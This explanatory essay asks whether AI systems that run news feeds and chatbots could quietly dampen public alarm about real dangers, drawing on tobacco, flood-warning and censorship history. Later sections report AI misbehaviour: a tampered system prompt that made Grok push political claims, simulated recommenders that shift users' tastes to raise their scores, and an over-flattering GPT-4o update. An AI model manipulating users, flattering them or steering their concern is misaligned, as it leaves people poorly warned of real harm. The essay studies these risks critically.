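# Could people notice an AI-shaped information environment that suppresses their alarm?

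## What would it mean to suppress alarm without lying?

People learn about most dangers, such as floods or a drug's side effects, second-hand from news, search engines, social media and, increasingly, chatbots. AI now shapes much of that material. Programs called recommenders choose and order what each user of a feed or site sees, and language models write and summarise text on request. If such systems gave warnings less space or gentler wording, the public could stay calm while a danger grew, even if everything it heard was true. No study has tested that whole scenario, so any answer to whether people would notice has to draw on studies of its parts, often in settings without AI.

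Risk perception is people's judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is. Alarm is concern strong enough to make people look for information, protect themselves or demand action. A smoker may judge the risk of cancer quite accurately without feeling alarm.

Drug safety alerts in the United States show that a true warning can get less attention when it is issued on a Friday. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes these alerts when it learns of new side effects in drugs already on sale, and for years it issued more of them on Fridays than on any other day. *The Friday Effect* (Diestre, Barber and Santaló, 2020) compared Friday alerts with the rest from 1999 to 2016. Social media users shared the Friday alerts 34% less, between 23% and 66% fewer news articles mentioned them, and they were 12% to 51% less likely to get any news coverage. Diestre and colleagues estimate that moving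 a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce drug-related side effects by 9% to 12% and drug-related deaths by 22% to 36%.

The figures on sharing and coverage are firmer than those on deaths, which come from the FDA's database of adverse event reports. *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022), a news article about the research, points out that the database includes unverified reports and cannot by itself show that a drug caused a harm. The 441 alerts also were not randomly assigned to weekdays, so the Friday ones may have differed in other ways. Joseph Ross of the Yale School of Medicine, who does not doubt the effect, says in the same article that the day matters much less than having an alert at all.

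It is also unclear whether anyone meant this to happen, though the harm to a patient who never heard about the side effect is the same either way. Companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts come out on a Friday. That looks suspicious, but Diestre and colleagues say they do not know how far the firms or the agency were aware of the effect. The FDA says it publishes as soon as it has the information.

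### The path of a warning

For a warning to work, a witness or an instrument has to detect the danger, someone has to report it, and a channel has to distribute the report. Then a person has to pay attention, become concerned and act. The Friday alerts lost force at distribution and attention. The flash flood in Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025 illustrates more of these steps.

The first steps in the warning process worked. The National Weather Service sent its first alert to mobile phones at 1:14 a.m., PBS reported. The first reports of flooding at low-lying crossings came 3 hours and 21 minutes after the first flash flood warning, according to the Texas Tribune's *Weather warnings gave officials a 3 hour, 21 minute window* (2025). The river at Hunt crested at 37.52 feet at 5:10 a.m., according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's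 Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The flood killed at least 135 people in central Texas, 117 of them in Kerr County.

The warnings never reached many residents and visitors, the meteorologist Alan Gerard told Smart Cities Dive. A phone alert may not arrive if the owner has opted out, has turned on airplane mode or has no connection to a provider. Local officials might have reached some of these people, but PBS cited reports that the county waited about 90 minutes after a firefighter's request to send alerts through CodeRed, a private system. Such failures could leave people unalarmed without anyone lying or wanting to keep them calm.

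Investigators can trace breakdowns like these afterwards, but other ways of weakening a warning look more like ordinary editing. One is omission, which can begin with the scientists. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives an example from 1984, when the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide. Because the public was worried about food and groundwater, the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. Reporters and politicians therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

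Ranking an accurate warning low can also suppress alarm. In the American phone alert system, the lowest grade of flash flood warning does not set off phones, so an office that kept to that grade could issue an accurate warning without setting off any phones. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the forecast office covering Kerr County avoids this by labelling every flash flood warning it issues "considerable" or "catastrophic".

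Distraction leaves the warning alone and works on the audience's attention. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, sorted 271,854 US news articles about risk, from 2000 to 2021, into topics. When Covid-19 arrived, the number of articles about health risks grew by 2,368%, while the opioid crisis and women's health got less attention. *Media amplification under the floodlight* uses the term "crowding out" for this. The pandemic was a real danger and nobody staged it to bury the opioid story, yet the opioid story shrank. (The study counted articles. It did not measure what readers felt.)

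Emergency planners treat scarce attention as a problem of its own. "Information management is not the same as attention management," the disaster consultant Art Botterell told Government Technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that it is harder for a chatbot to get someone's attention in the first place than to be persuasive. Simon offers this as a reason to worry less about AI persuasion, but it is less reassuring about the dampening of alarm. Anyone raising an alarm has to win attention, and the alarm can fail simply because people's attention went elsewhere.

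People who read a warning seldom act at once. They try to understand it, decide whether to believe it, work out whether it applies to them and check with others, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of decades of research. Warnings are more likely to prompt timely action when they include what to do, by when, in which places, what the hazard could do and who is issuing the message. A soothing version of a flood warning therefore needs no false statement. It could omit the street names and the deadline, or open with how rare such floods are, and readers would probably spend longer checking with their neighbours.

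Delay can occur at any point on the path. Diestre and colleagues found that the gap between Friday alerts and the others was smaller when they looked at longer periods after the announcement. This is consistent with the news reaching doctors and patients eventually, after some of them had gone on using the drug.

### Amplification and attenuation

The best-known account of how warnings gain and lose force is the social amplification of risk framework, which Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. They wanted to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern. They borrowed from communications theory the idea that a signal passes from a source through transmitters to a receiver, and that each transmitter strengthens some parts of the signal and weakens others. For risk, the transmitters, which they call "stations", include scientists, public agencies,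 news media, activist groups, friends and the recipients themselves.

The process has two stages. In the first, information about the danger travels, and its effect depends on how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what associations it carries. In the second, people and institutions respond, and the effects of their responses can spread to other places and industries. A familiar kind of disaster may provoke little response even when many people die. Kasperson and colleagues contrast a train wreck with a small nuclear reactor accident, which may frighten people far more because it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the system.

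Attenuation is the framework's term for weakening. The 1988 examples are indoor radon (a radioactive gas), smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins (carcinogens found in peanut butter), all well-documented hazards in which the public took relatively little interest. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a 2022 review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, reports that most later research has concerned amplification, even though attenuation is just as prevalent. The review also adds social media to the list of stations. It describes one study of attenuation in the American opioid crisis, which found that before 2011 the signs of harm kept growing while the public response stayed muted, and this let the crisis become a national emergency. The study also found that the framework barely addresses economic incentives, a gap that matters more when the station is a company's product.

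Critics have a more basic complaint, which is that calling a risk amplified or attenuated assumes it had a proper size. A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, notes that the framework has faced questions from the outset about whether the coverage or the risk is amplified. Kasperson and colleagues themselves denied that one can separate a "true" risk from a socially "distorted" one. This is a problem for anyone who says that a public is too calm, because the claim seems to need an official figure for how worried people ought to be.

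### When calm is justified

Some attenuation is indispensable, as Kasperson and colleagues say, because people face more risks each day than they could worry about. Too much alarm also does damage. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdowns and restarts are by far the riskiest parts of running a reactor. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25%, which hurt French makers as well as Swiss ones.

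False alarms can also weaken the next warning. In *Community responses to communication campaigns for influenza A (H1N1)*, a focus group study of the swine flu pandemic, ordinary participants spent much of the discussion reassuring one another that it was a "media beat-up". One recalled that people had called bird flu the next big flu, "and it wasn't". Focus groups cannot show how common this reaction was, but it is a reason not to aim for maximum concern. A better standard is concern that matches the danger.

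Dampening is any influence that makes people's concern less responsive to real danger, whether or not anyone intends it. Tobacco companies combined it with deception long before AI, but dampening, unlike deception, doesn't require giving people false beliefs. Someone who never hears about a drug's side effect may have fewer true beliefs about the drug without having any false ones. Dampening also differs from censorship, because a censor stops people from publishing or reading something, whereas anyone could still read the Friday alerts on the FDA's website.

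Justified reassurance is the hardest case to tell apart from suppression, because both leave people less worried than they were. The difference shows only when the danger changes. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is benign lowers the patient's concern for a good reason. If the next scan showed a tumour, the doctor would say so and the patient's concern would rise sharply. Under a dampening influence, the same scan would raise concern much less.

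### A line for concern

A simple equation makes this precise:

C = a + bH

Here H is the danger and C is the public's concern, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The number a is the concern people would feel if there were no danger. The number b is their responsiveness, or how much concern rises when danger rises by one point. Dampening lowers b. Good news about the danger lowers H but leaves b unchanged, so concern falls now and can rise again later.

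Take two publics facing the same danger, which grows from 20 to 60. The numbers are illustrative and come from no survey.

| | Concern when H = 20 | Concern when H = 60 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive public (a = 10, b = 0.8) | 26 | 58 | 32 |
| Dampened public (a = 22, b = 0.2) | 26 | 34 | 8 |

At the start, concern is 26 in both publics, so a pollster who measured it only then could not tell that one of them would barely react to what was coming. With no danger at all, the dampened public would even be the more worried of the two, at 22 against 10, so a generally anxious population does not prove that warnings are getting through.

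The gap has practical consequences if people act only when their concern reaches some level, say 50. The responsive public reaches that level when danger reaches 50. The dampened public never does, because its concern is only 42 even at the maximum danger of 100. For the people in Kerr County who received no warning and noticed nothing until the water came, b was effectively zero, so their concern stayed at the value a however high the river rose.

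The equation also partly addresses criticism of the amplification framework, because estimating b does not require anyone to say how worried the public should be. It does require an agreed measure of how much the danger has grown. It also requires a comparison with the same hazard without the suspected influence, since people react more strongly to some kinds of danger than to others regardless of that influence. The Friday alerts come fairly close to such a comparison, because one agency issued the same type of warning on different days, but Diestre and colleagues measured coverage and side effects rather than concern.

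A straight line is a simplification, since real concern may jump after a single vivid event or wear off while the danger remains. But even with a more complicated curve, a single poll could not distinguish a dampened public from a responsive one. A reading of 34 could come from the dampened public at a danger of 60, or from the responsive public at a danger of 30, when 34 is about the right amount of worry. Telling them apart requires readings at two or more levels of danger, and a measure of the danger that does not depend on the channels suspected of dampening concern.

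## How did companies and governments dampen alarm before AI?

Smoking is the best-documented case. Gallup began asking Americans in 1954 whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, and doctors could count the deaths independently of public opinion. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now hosts 14 million documents that tobacco companies created about their advertising, research and political activities, so historians can compare what the companies wanted people to believe with what people did believe.

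### Doubt as a product

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to make a well-supported danger look uncertain. The tobacco industry's version began after 1950, when researchers in Britain and the United States published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review.

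In January 1954 the tobacco companies jointly ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million Americans. They promised to support impartial research and wrote that distinguished authorities saw "no proof" that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. That claim was misleading, because some of those authorities thought the cancer theory might have merit and wanted more research. A 1953 document in the files of Hill's firm described the purpose more openly, as "to free millions of Americans from the guilty fear" that would come with every cigarette.

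Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, but much of the science it paid for had little to do with cigarettes. Clarence Cook Little, who chaired its scientific board, testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey of scientists with council grants, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how industry lawyers helped choose projects. In *Cigarette makers pioneered many of our black arts of disinformation* (2014), the Stanford historian Robert Proctor calls the result "distraction research" and counts ten Nobel prizes among its products, which suggests that the science could be excellent and still serve as a distraction.

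As long as the research went on, the companies could ask everyone to wait for more proof. Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, described the strategy in a 1972 memo as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Executives often did deny it, though. In 1971 the chairman of Philip Morris said on television that the company did not believe cigarettes were hazardous. Yet in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the rival firm R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer.

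The best-known line in the archive, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 proposal at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its author was probably Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, though SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* calls that an educated guess. The proposal was to add text about smoking and disease to cigarette advertisements, and the company tested such advertisements for its Kool brand on focus groups. The author reasoned that the company could not remove the "body of fact" against smoking from the public's mind, but could set up a controversy to compete with it.

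Cigarette companies also sold low-tar cigarettes to smokers who worried anyway. The first Surgeon General's report on smoking reawakened public concern in January 1964. According to the National Cancer Institute (2001), quitting was hard because nicotine is addictive, and advertising convinced many smokers that switching to a cigarette with less tar was a meaningful step towards health. Smokers who switched had acted on their alarm, but they were still smoking, and milder smoke is easier to inhale deeply, which cancelled out any benefit.

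### How the tobacco papers came out

Scientists outside the tobacco industry could tell early on that its public position conflicted with the evidence, but they could not see how many of the industry's own scientists agreed with them until internal documents leaked. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, Merrell Williams took documents from a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, and an unknown person using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set of them to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. One was a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel assessed the damage that the coming Surgeon General's report might do.

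*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), published 41 years after the Frank Statement, introduced a series of studies of these papers and others from Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) credits this research with turning tobacco control away from partnership with the industry. Historians also presented this history in court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* is the testimony of a Harvard historian of medicine whom the government called as an expert against Philip Morris.

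The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway regard tobacco's methods as a playbook that others later adopted, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a 2026 review. The sugar industry started earlier, though, forming its Sugar Research Foundation in 1943. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

The sugar industry also applied pressure at a different stage. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the industry worked on the planning of a federal programme against tooth decay, which began in 1971 and concentrated on making sugar less harmful. Cigarette makers were disputing a warning that people had already heard, but influence over which questions scientists study can stop a warning from being written at all. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*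 recounts how the evidence here too sat in old records for decades, until a dentist, Cristin Kearns, found some of them.

### How much did the doubt matter?

*North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) gathers decades of polls that show where the warning about cigarettes failed. In 1954, 82% of Americans in one Gallup poll and 90% in another had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it. Cancer was the disease they dreaded most. The warning had reached people and got their attention, but many did not accept it, which is the step where manufactured doubt works.

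The companies later used this gap in court. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), Proctor complains that they were fighting lawsuits by arguing that everyone had always known smoking was bad. Nearly everyone had heard the claim, but that doesn't mean they knew it was true.

| Gallup poll | Americans who believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer |
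|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% |
| June–July 1957 | 50% |
| July 1958 | 44% |
| May 1960 | 50% |
| June 1962 | 47% |
| July 1963 | 53% |
| March 1964 | 62% |
| July 1969 | 67% |
| August 1977 | 81% |

From 1957 to 1962, belief stayed around half even as the evidence accumulated, which is consistent with a public that had low responsiveness. Belief then rose nine points between July 1963 and March 1964, a period that includes the Surgeon General's report. Many people may have been waiting for an official verdict, as the companies had encouraged them to do.

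It is much harder to say what the polls would have shown without the campaign. Gallup first asked the question in the month of the Frank Statement, so there is no earlier reading to compare. Canada is not a very useful comparison either. Belief there rose from about 38% in 1954 to 54% in 1963, almost exactly as in the United States, but Duch and colleagues note that media consumption in the two countries was similar, so Canadians may have picked up the same doubt from the news.

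Berridge's *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* reports that the British tobacco industry had closer relationships with government than the American industry had, and did not rely on public relations. The British response was still slow. *Smoking and Health*, a period article in The Atlantic, puts the government's income from tobacco tax at £850 million a year. The Medical Research Council had advised ministers that smoking caused lung cancer, but the Minister of Health left local authorities to publicise the risk. Advertising could far exceed these warnings without anyone disputing the science. From 1956 to 1960, local authorities spent £3,624 on educational material about smoking, while the industry spent £38 million on advertising, more than 10,000 times as much.

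Smokers and their doctors had their own reasons to resist evidence linking smoking to cancer. Most doctors and scientists smoked in 1950, and many were as unreceptive as the general public. Accepting the link did not quickly lead people to quit, either. The share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% from 1944 to 1972, by which time about 70% of the public accepted the link. It then fell from 43% to 28% by 1989. Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* notes that the decline began just after cigarette advertising ended on radio and television, and suggests that restrictions on marketing and on smoking in public may have achieved more than education did. Addiction would also explain part of the delay.

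A 1959 poll for Philip Morris found that many smokers thought cigarettes were bad for them but showed surprisingly little concern, so they perceived the risk without being alarmed by it. In the 1972 memo, Panzer judged that the strategy had worked in litigation and politics but was rapidly failing as public relations. Panzer was arguing for a new plan and had a reason to be gloomy, but the polls support the memo. The campaign probably slowed the spread of belief, though these figures don't show by how much. The case that it delayed lawsuits and regulation is stronger, and the companies could do that without convincing most of the public.

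### Changing the subject

Distraction, unlike a campaign of doubt, doesn't have to keep mentioning the danger. The best evidence of a government using it comes from China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, tested a long-held belief among journalists, scholars and internet users that the government paid people, supposedly 50 cents a post, to argue with its critics online. They used emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. An anonymous blogger had released two years of these emails in December 2014. Government employees had been sending the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, and the researchers found 43,757 posts in the emails.

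King and colleagues read and classified a random sample of 200 posts. None of the posts argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. Using a statistical method, the researchers then estimated that about 80% of the whole set was cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% was uncontroversial praise or suggestions. The employees might have reported only their tamest work, so the researchers also collected everything they could find from the leaked accounts on Weibo, a site similar to Twitter. Cheerleading made up 51% of that larger set, and argument made up 6%. They found a similar pattern in suspected accounts from 100 other counties.

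The posts came in bursts. On the day of riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district reported by 8 p.m. that it had created hundreds of posts about local economic development and similar subjects. King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people from events that might bring them onto the streets.

That inference is plausible, but other bursts fit it less well. By far the largest, with more than 18,000 posts, came at the Qingming festival, when families honour their dead. King and colleagues point out that the festival has been a focus for protests, but a propaganda office might well praise martyrs that day even if it expected no protests. The two bursts that followed unexpected events account for only about a tenth of the archive.

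The national estimate of 448 million posts a year is rougher. The archive contained 30,215 posts from a single year. The researchers found about five times as many suspected accounts in the district as the archive listed, so they increased the number of posts by the same factor, to 154,216. They then scaled up by the number of internet users, first to Jiangxi province and then to all of China, but could not give a margin of error. They assumed Jiangxi had about 20 million internet users in the first step but 14.68 million in the second, which raised the estimate. Applying the district's rate directly to China's 618 million users gives about 328 million posts.

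The operation was very large by either figure, but it produced a small share of what people were posting. King and colleagues estimate that about 212 million of the fabricated posts were on commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year, so the share there was below 0.3%. It would be higher during bursts, at the moments that matter. The researchers say they could not measure how distracting the posts were, so their study is good evidence of attempted flooding but no evidence that it lowered anyone's concern.

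Chinese internet users suspected that the government was planting posts, but they looked for arguments when the real posts were mostly cheerleading. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom others had accused of working for the government. Argument and taunting made up 65% of these and cheerleading only 5%, close to the reverse of the real posts. The accused included a comedian and a former chief economist of the World Bank. The researchers had also expected to find arguments before they analysed the emails.

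When an early draft of the study became international news, the *Global Times*, a state-owned newspaper, defended "public opinion guidance" in an editorial and claimed that Chinese society generally agreed it was necessary. But 63% of the Weibo posts that took a position on it were critical. People who post about such a story don't represent the whole country, but many people evidently minded once they knew about the guidance.

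Internal documents exposed the Chinese posts within about two years and the tobacco strategy after four decades. This comparison cannot include campaigns that nobody leaked, so it probably makes exposure look quicker and more likely than it is.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored*, Margaret Roberts divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read something. Friction means making information slower or more expensive to get, for example by slowing a website down or moving a page lower in search results. Flooding means publishing so much other material that a warning gets less attention.

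A threat frightens only people who know about it, but friction and flooding can go unnoticed. Roberts told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that most internet users are impatient, so making some things slightly easier to reach and others slightly harder can greatly change what they read. A user who gives up on a slow page may blame the connection. Determined users can still reach the information, and Roberts argues that this incomplete censorship serves a government better than a complete block.

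Obvious censorship can backfire, because people realize there is something to hide. Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what happened after the Chinese government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014. In one day, an app for getting around blocks rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China. About 53% of active Instagram users kept using the site, and the tools they used to do so also gave them access to Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years. Some who had shown no interest in politics began to engage with topics related to protests under way at the time.

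Hobbs and Roberts attribute this backlash mainly to habit and people wanting their photographs back, rather than to political anger. The finding is therefore less encouraging than it first appears, because the backlash depended on millions of people losing something they used every day, all at once. Before the Instagram block, only about 0.026% of Chinese internet users were on Twitter, so the older block on Twitter had been working well. Suppressing a warning before it reaches people disrupts no habit, so it gives them no similar reason to look for a way around the censorship.

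Visible censorship sometimes works because it scares people into silence, but a government has to weigh that against the risk of a backlash. The quiet methods have a different weakness, which Roberts calls an "Achilles heel" in Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. During a crisis, people will go to some trouble for information, and small obstacles no longer stop them. This may help with a riot or an explosion. It helps less with a danger like smoking, because the deaths were spread over decades and no single crisis sent everyone looking for the truth.

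## Why might an AI-run information system come to favour calm?

The tobacco industry needed lawyers, scientists and public relations firms to spread doubt, and the propaganda office in Zhanggong relied on government employees to write its posts. An AI system can reach a large audience without all those people, and it might favour calm for three reasons. Its owner could instruct it to play down a danger. Its training could reward it for keeping people calm, even if nobody intended that. It might also benefit when its supervisors aren't worried. The evidence is strongest for the first reason, because it includes a real case. The evidence for the second comes mostly from simulations, and the third is so far supported by little more than an argument.

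### One change to the instructions

A chatbot's answers depend partly on its system prompt, written instructions from the company that users usually don't see. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that someone had got around its review process for such changes.

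This change spread misleading alarm, so it isn't an example of dampening. But the same access would have let someone tell Grok to play down a real danger, and one edit would have reached everyone who asked Grok about that danger on X.

Users noticed the change quickly because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) reported their complaints the same day. According to SpaceDaily, Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed that the prompt had contained such a direction. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The Decoder (2025) reports that the prompts then appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that xAI had also blamed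 an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

Later changes were harder to spot from a single answer. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to assume that some media information is biased, Fortune (2025) reported. The New York Times put 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation to Grok under successive system prompts, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes, and found that Grok's answers shifted that month. By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025), so Musk's control was evidently imperfect.

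When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer to the same question became low fertility rates, WUSF (2025) reported. A ranking of threats is a matter of opinion, so neither answer would have looked like a malfunction to someone who asked only once. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* says that the adjustments to Grok also included downplaying right-wing violence. That would be the closest Grok has come to dampening alarm, though the article mentions it only briefly and gives no examples.

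Published prompts help outsiders run tests like the Times's, but a company can also change a chatbot through training, which leaves no trace in the prompt. A company has the most obvious motive to keep people calm when its own product is the danger, as with the cigarette makers.

### Training that changes the audience

A recommender could learn to calm people down without anyone telling it to. If a company judges its news recommender by how accurately it predicts users' clicks, the recommender can improve its score by learning more about its users, but the score also rises if the users become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a small simulated news site to test when training would lead a recommender to change its users.

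The simulated users came in several types, each with its own interests and level of loyalty to the site. At every step the recommender chose which kind of article to put at the top. When a user saw an article, users of that type became more interested in its topic, and they became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article appealed to them. Krueger and colleagues trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others in groups of 20, replacing the worst fifth of each group with copies of the best fifth every ten steps. They measured success by accuracy in both cases.

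The competing recommenders became accurate sooner, but their users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. In a typical run, one type of user made up the whole audience after a few hundred steps. A likely reason for these changes is that recommenders whose past choices had made their audiences more predictable scored better and were copied, though none had planned this. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so better systems may be more prone to it.

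Krueger and colleagues built some drift into the simulation, so the drift itself proves nothing about real sites. They found that a seemingly technical change in the training method increased it. As a remedy, they tried rotating recommenders among separate audiences so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that maximised engagement for only the user's next choice with one that maximised it over a series of choices. Their simulated users gradually adopted whatever tastes the feed made easiest to satisfy. The second recommender got more engagement (7.49 against 5.71) but moved users' tastes much further from where they started.

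The researchers also scored the same choices by users' original tastes, which gave 1.99 for the short-sighted recommender and −0.08 for the far-sighted one. The far-sighted recommender kept users engaged, but with material they would originally have found worthless. When the researchers penalised it for shifting people's tastes, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by original tastes rose to 6.21. A designer who looks for this problem may therefore be able to reduce it.

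Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that would reward a recommender for changing its users, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. Neither simulation included alarm or calm. The recommenders moved users towards being predictable or easy to satisfy, which might equally describe a reassured person or an angry one.

### Clicks today or users next month

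Frightening headlines get more clicks on social media than soothing ones, so a system that learns from clicks ought to make people more worried. This holds when the owner judges the system by today's clicks, but the result can change when the owner cares about how long people stay.

In an example with invented numbers, a user who sees alarming posts clicks 0.30 times a day on average and has a 90% chance of returning the next day. A user who sees calming posts clicks 0.20 times a day but has a 95% chance of returning. One in ten of the alarmed users leaves each day, so they stay for 1/0.10 = 10 days on average. The calm users stay for 1/0.05 = 20 days. Expected lifetime clicks are 0.30 × 10 = 3 for an alarmed user and 0.20 × 20 = 4 for a calm one.

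| Period over which the owner counts clicks | Alarming posts | Calming posts |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First 7 days | 1.57 | 1.21 |
| First 30 days | 2.87 | 3.14 |
| User's whole time on the site | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The calm feed overtakes the alarming one on day 22. A company would therefore choose the alarming feed after a two-week test but the calm one after a month-long test, without having any view about how worried the public should be. Carroll and colleagues described optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend, so feeds that have rewarded alarm in the past may not continue to do so.

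The example depends heavily on the return rates. If alarming posts brought back more than 92.5% of users each day, they would do better than calm ones over any period. That could happen if the audience changes. Krueger and colleagues note that an outlet with inflammatory content may attract people with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. The people who remain may then be those who return for more alarm.

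Even a feed that rewards alarm can leave people poorly warned. In the equation C = a + bH, a feed that is equally frightening every day raises a, the concern people would feel without any danger. A feed raises b, people's responsiveness to danger, only if its coverage of a danger grows with the danger. Posts chosen for clicks may be about something else, and then they compete with the warning for attention, as news about Covid-19 crowded out the opioid crisis.

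A preference for calming posts lowers b only if it persists as the danger rises. Users might well abandon a feed that hid a flood from them, because they'd find out within hours, so a far-sighted recommender could learn to pass on flood warnings. It wouldn't learn to pass on warnings about a danger like smoking in the same way, because its users could keep returning happily for decades.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

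Short-term feedback can steer chatbots towards comforting answers from the start. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and an answer that agrees with the user is pleasant to read. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

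A flattering chatbot might tell a worried person that the worry is justified and a calm person that there is nothing to fear, so flattery doesn't always reassure. But since neither answer would depend much on the actual danger, flattery could also lower people's responsiveness to it. A calm person would be especially hard to alert, because the chatbot would reinforce their calm.

People may also find reassurance more convincing from a trusted companion than from a news feed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that most people cannot easily get limitless affection and patience from other humans, that AI can readily supply it, and that a growing number of users describe chatbots as close friends. They also expect people to rely on AI for news and analysis. A chatbot that always soothes a user who considers it a friend could then also be that user's main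 source of information about threats.

### Sources a chatbot can't reach

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so their account of a danger depends on which pages they can find and open. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) is named for the way routine decisions at AI companies gradually change which sources people's information comes from. Paywalls, commercial deals and restrictions on crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) all contribute, and each may make sense to the company involved.

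Their main example is Reddit, a discussion site where people compare products and medical treatments. From 18 July to 7 August 2026, it supplied 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. The share began to fall on 8 August, the day ChatGPT changed how it sends out search queries, and averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Reddit has a licensing deal with OpenAI, so a licence evidently does not guarantee that a chatbot will keep citing a source.

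A similar drop in September 2025, from about 10% to 2%, coincided with a change at Google that stopped automated tools from retrieving 100 search results at once. Outside analysts took weeks to identify this possible explanation, and the marketing firm Semrush doubted that it could account for the whole decline.

A chatbot that stops consulting Reddit could lose rumours as well as warnings, so it is not obvious which way this would skew its answers. But patients may describe a drug's side effect on Reddit long before the FDA issues an alert, and the chatbot would miss those early reports.

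Out-of-date sources favour calm, at least about new dangers, because they omit hazards discovered since their last update. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's models write, appears not to have updated any article between 24 April 2026 and late August, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review. One analysis estimated that about 356,000 citations in AI systems' answers led to Grokipedia. Users of another company's chatbot may not know that an answer came from there.

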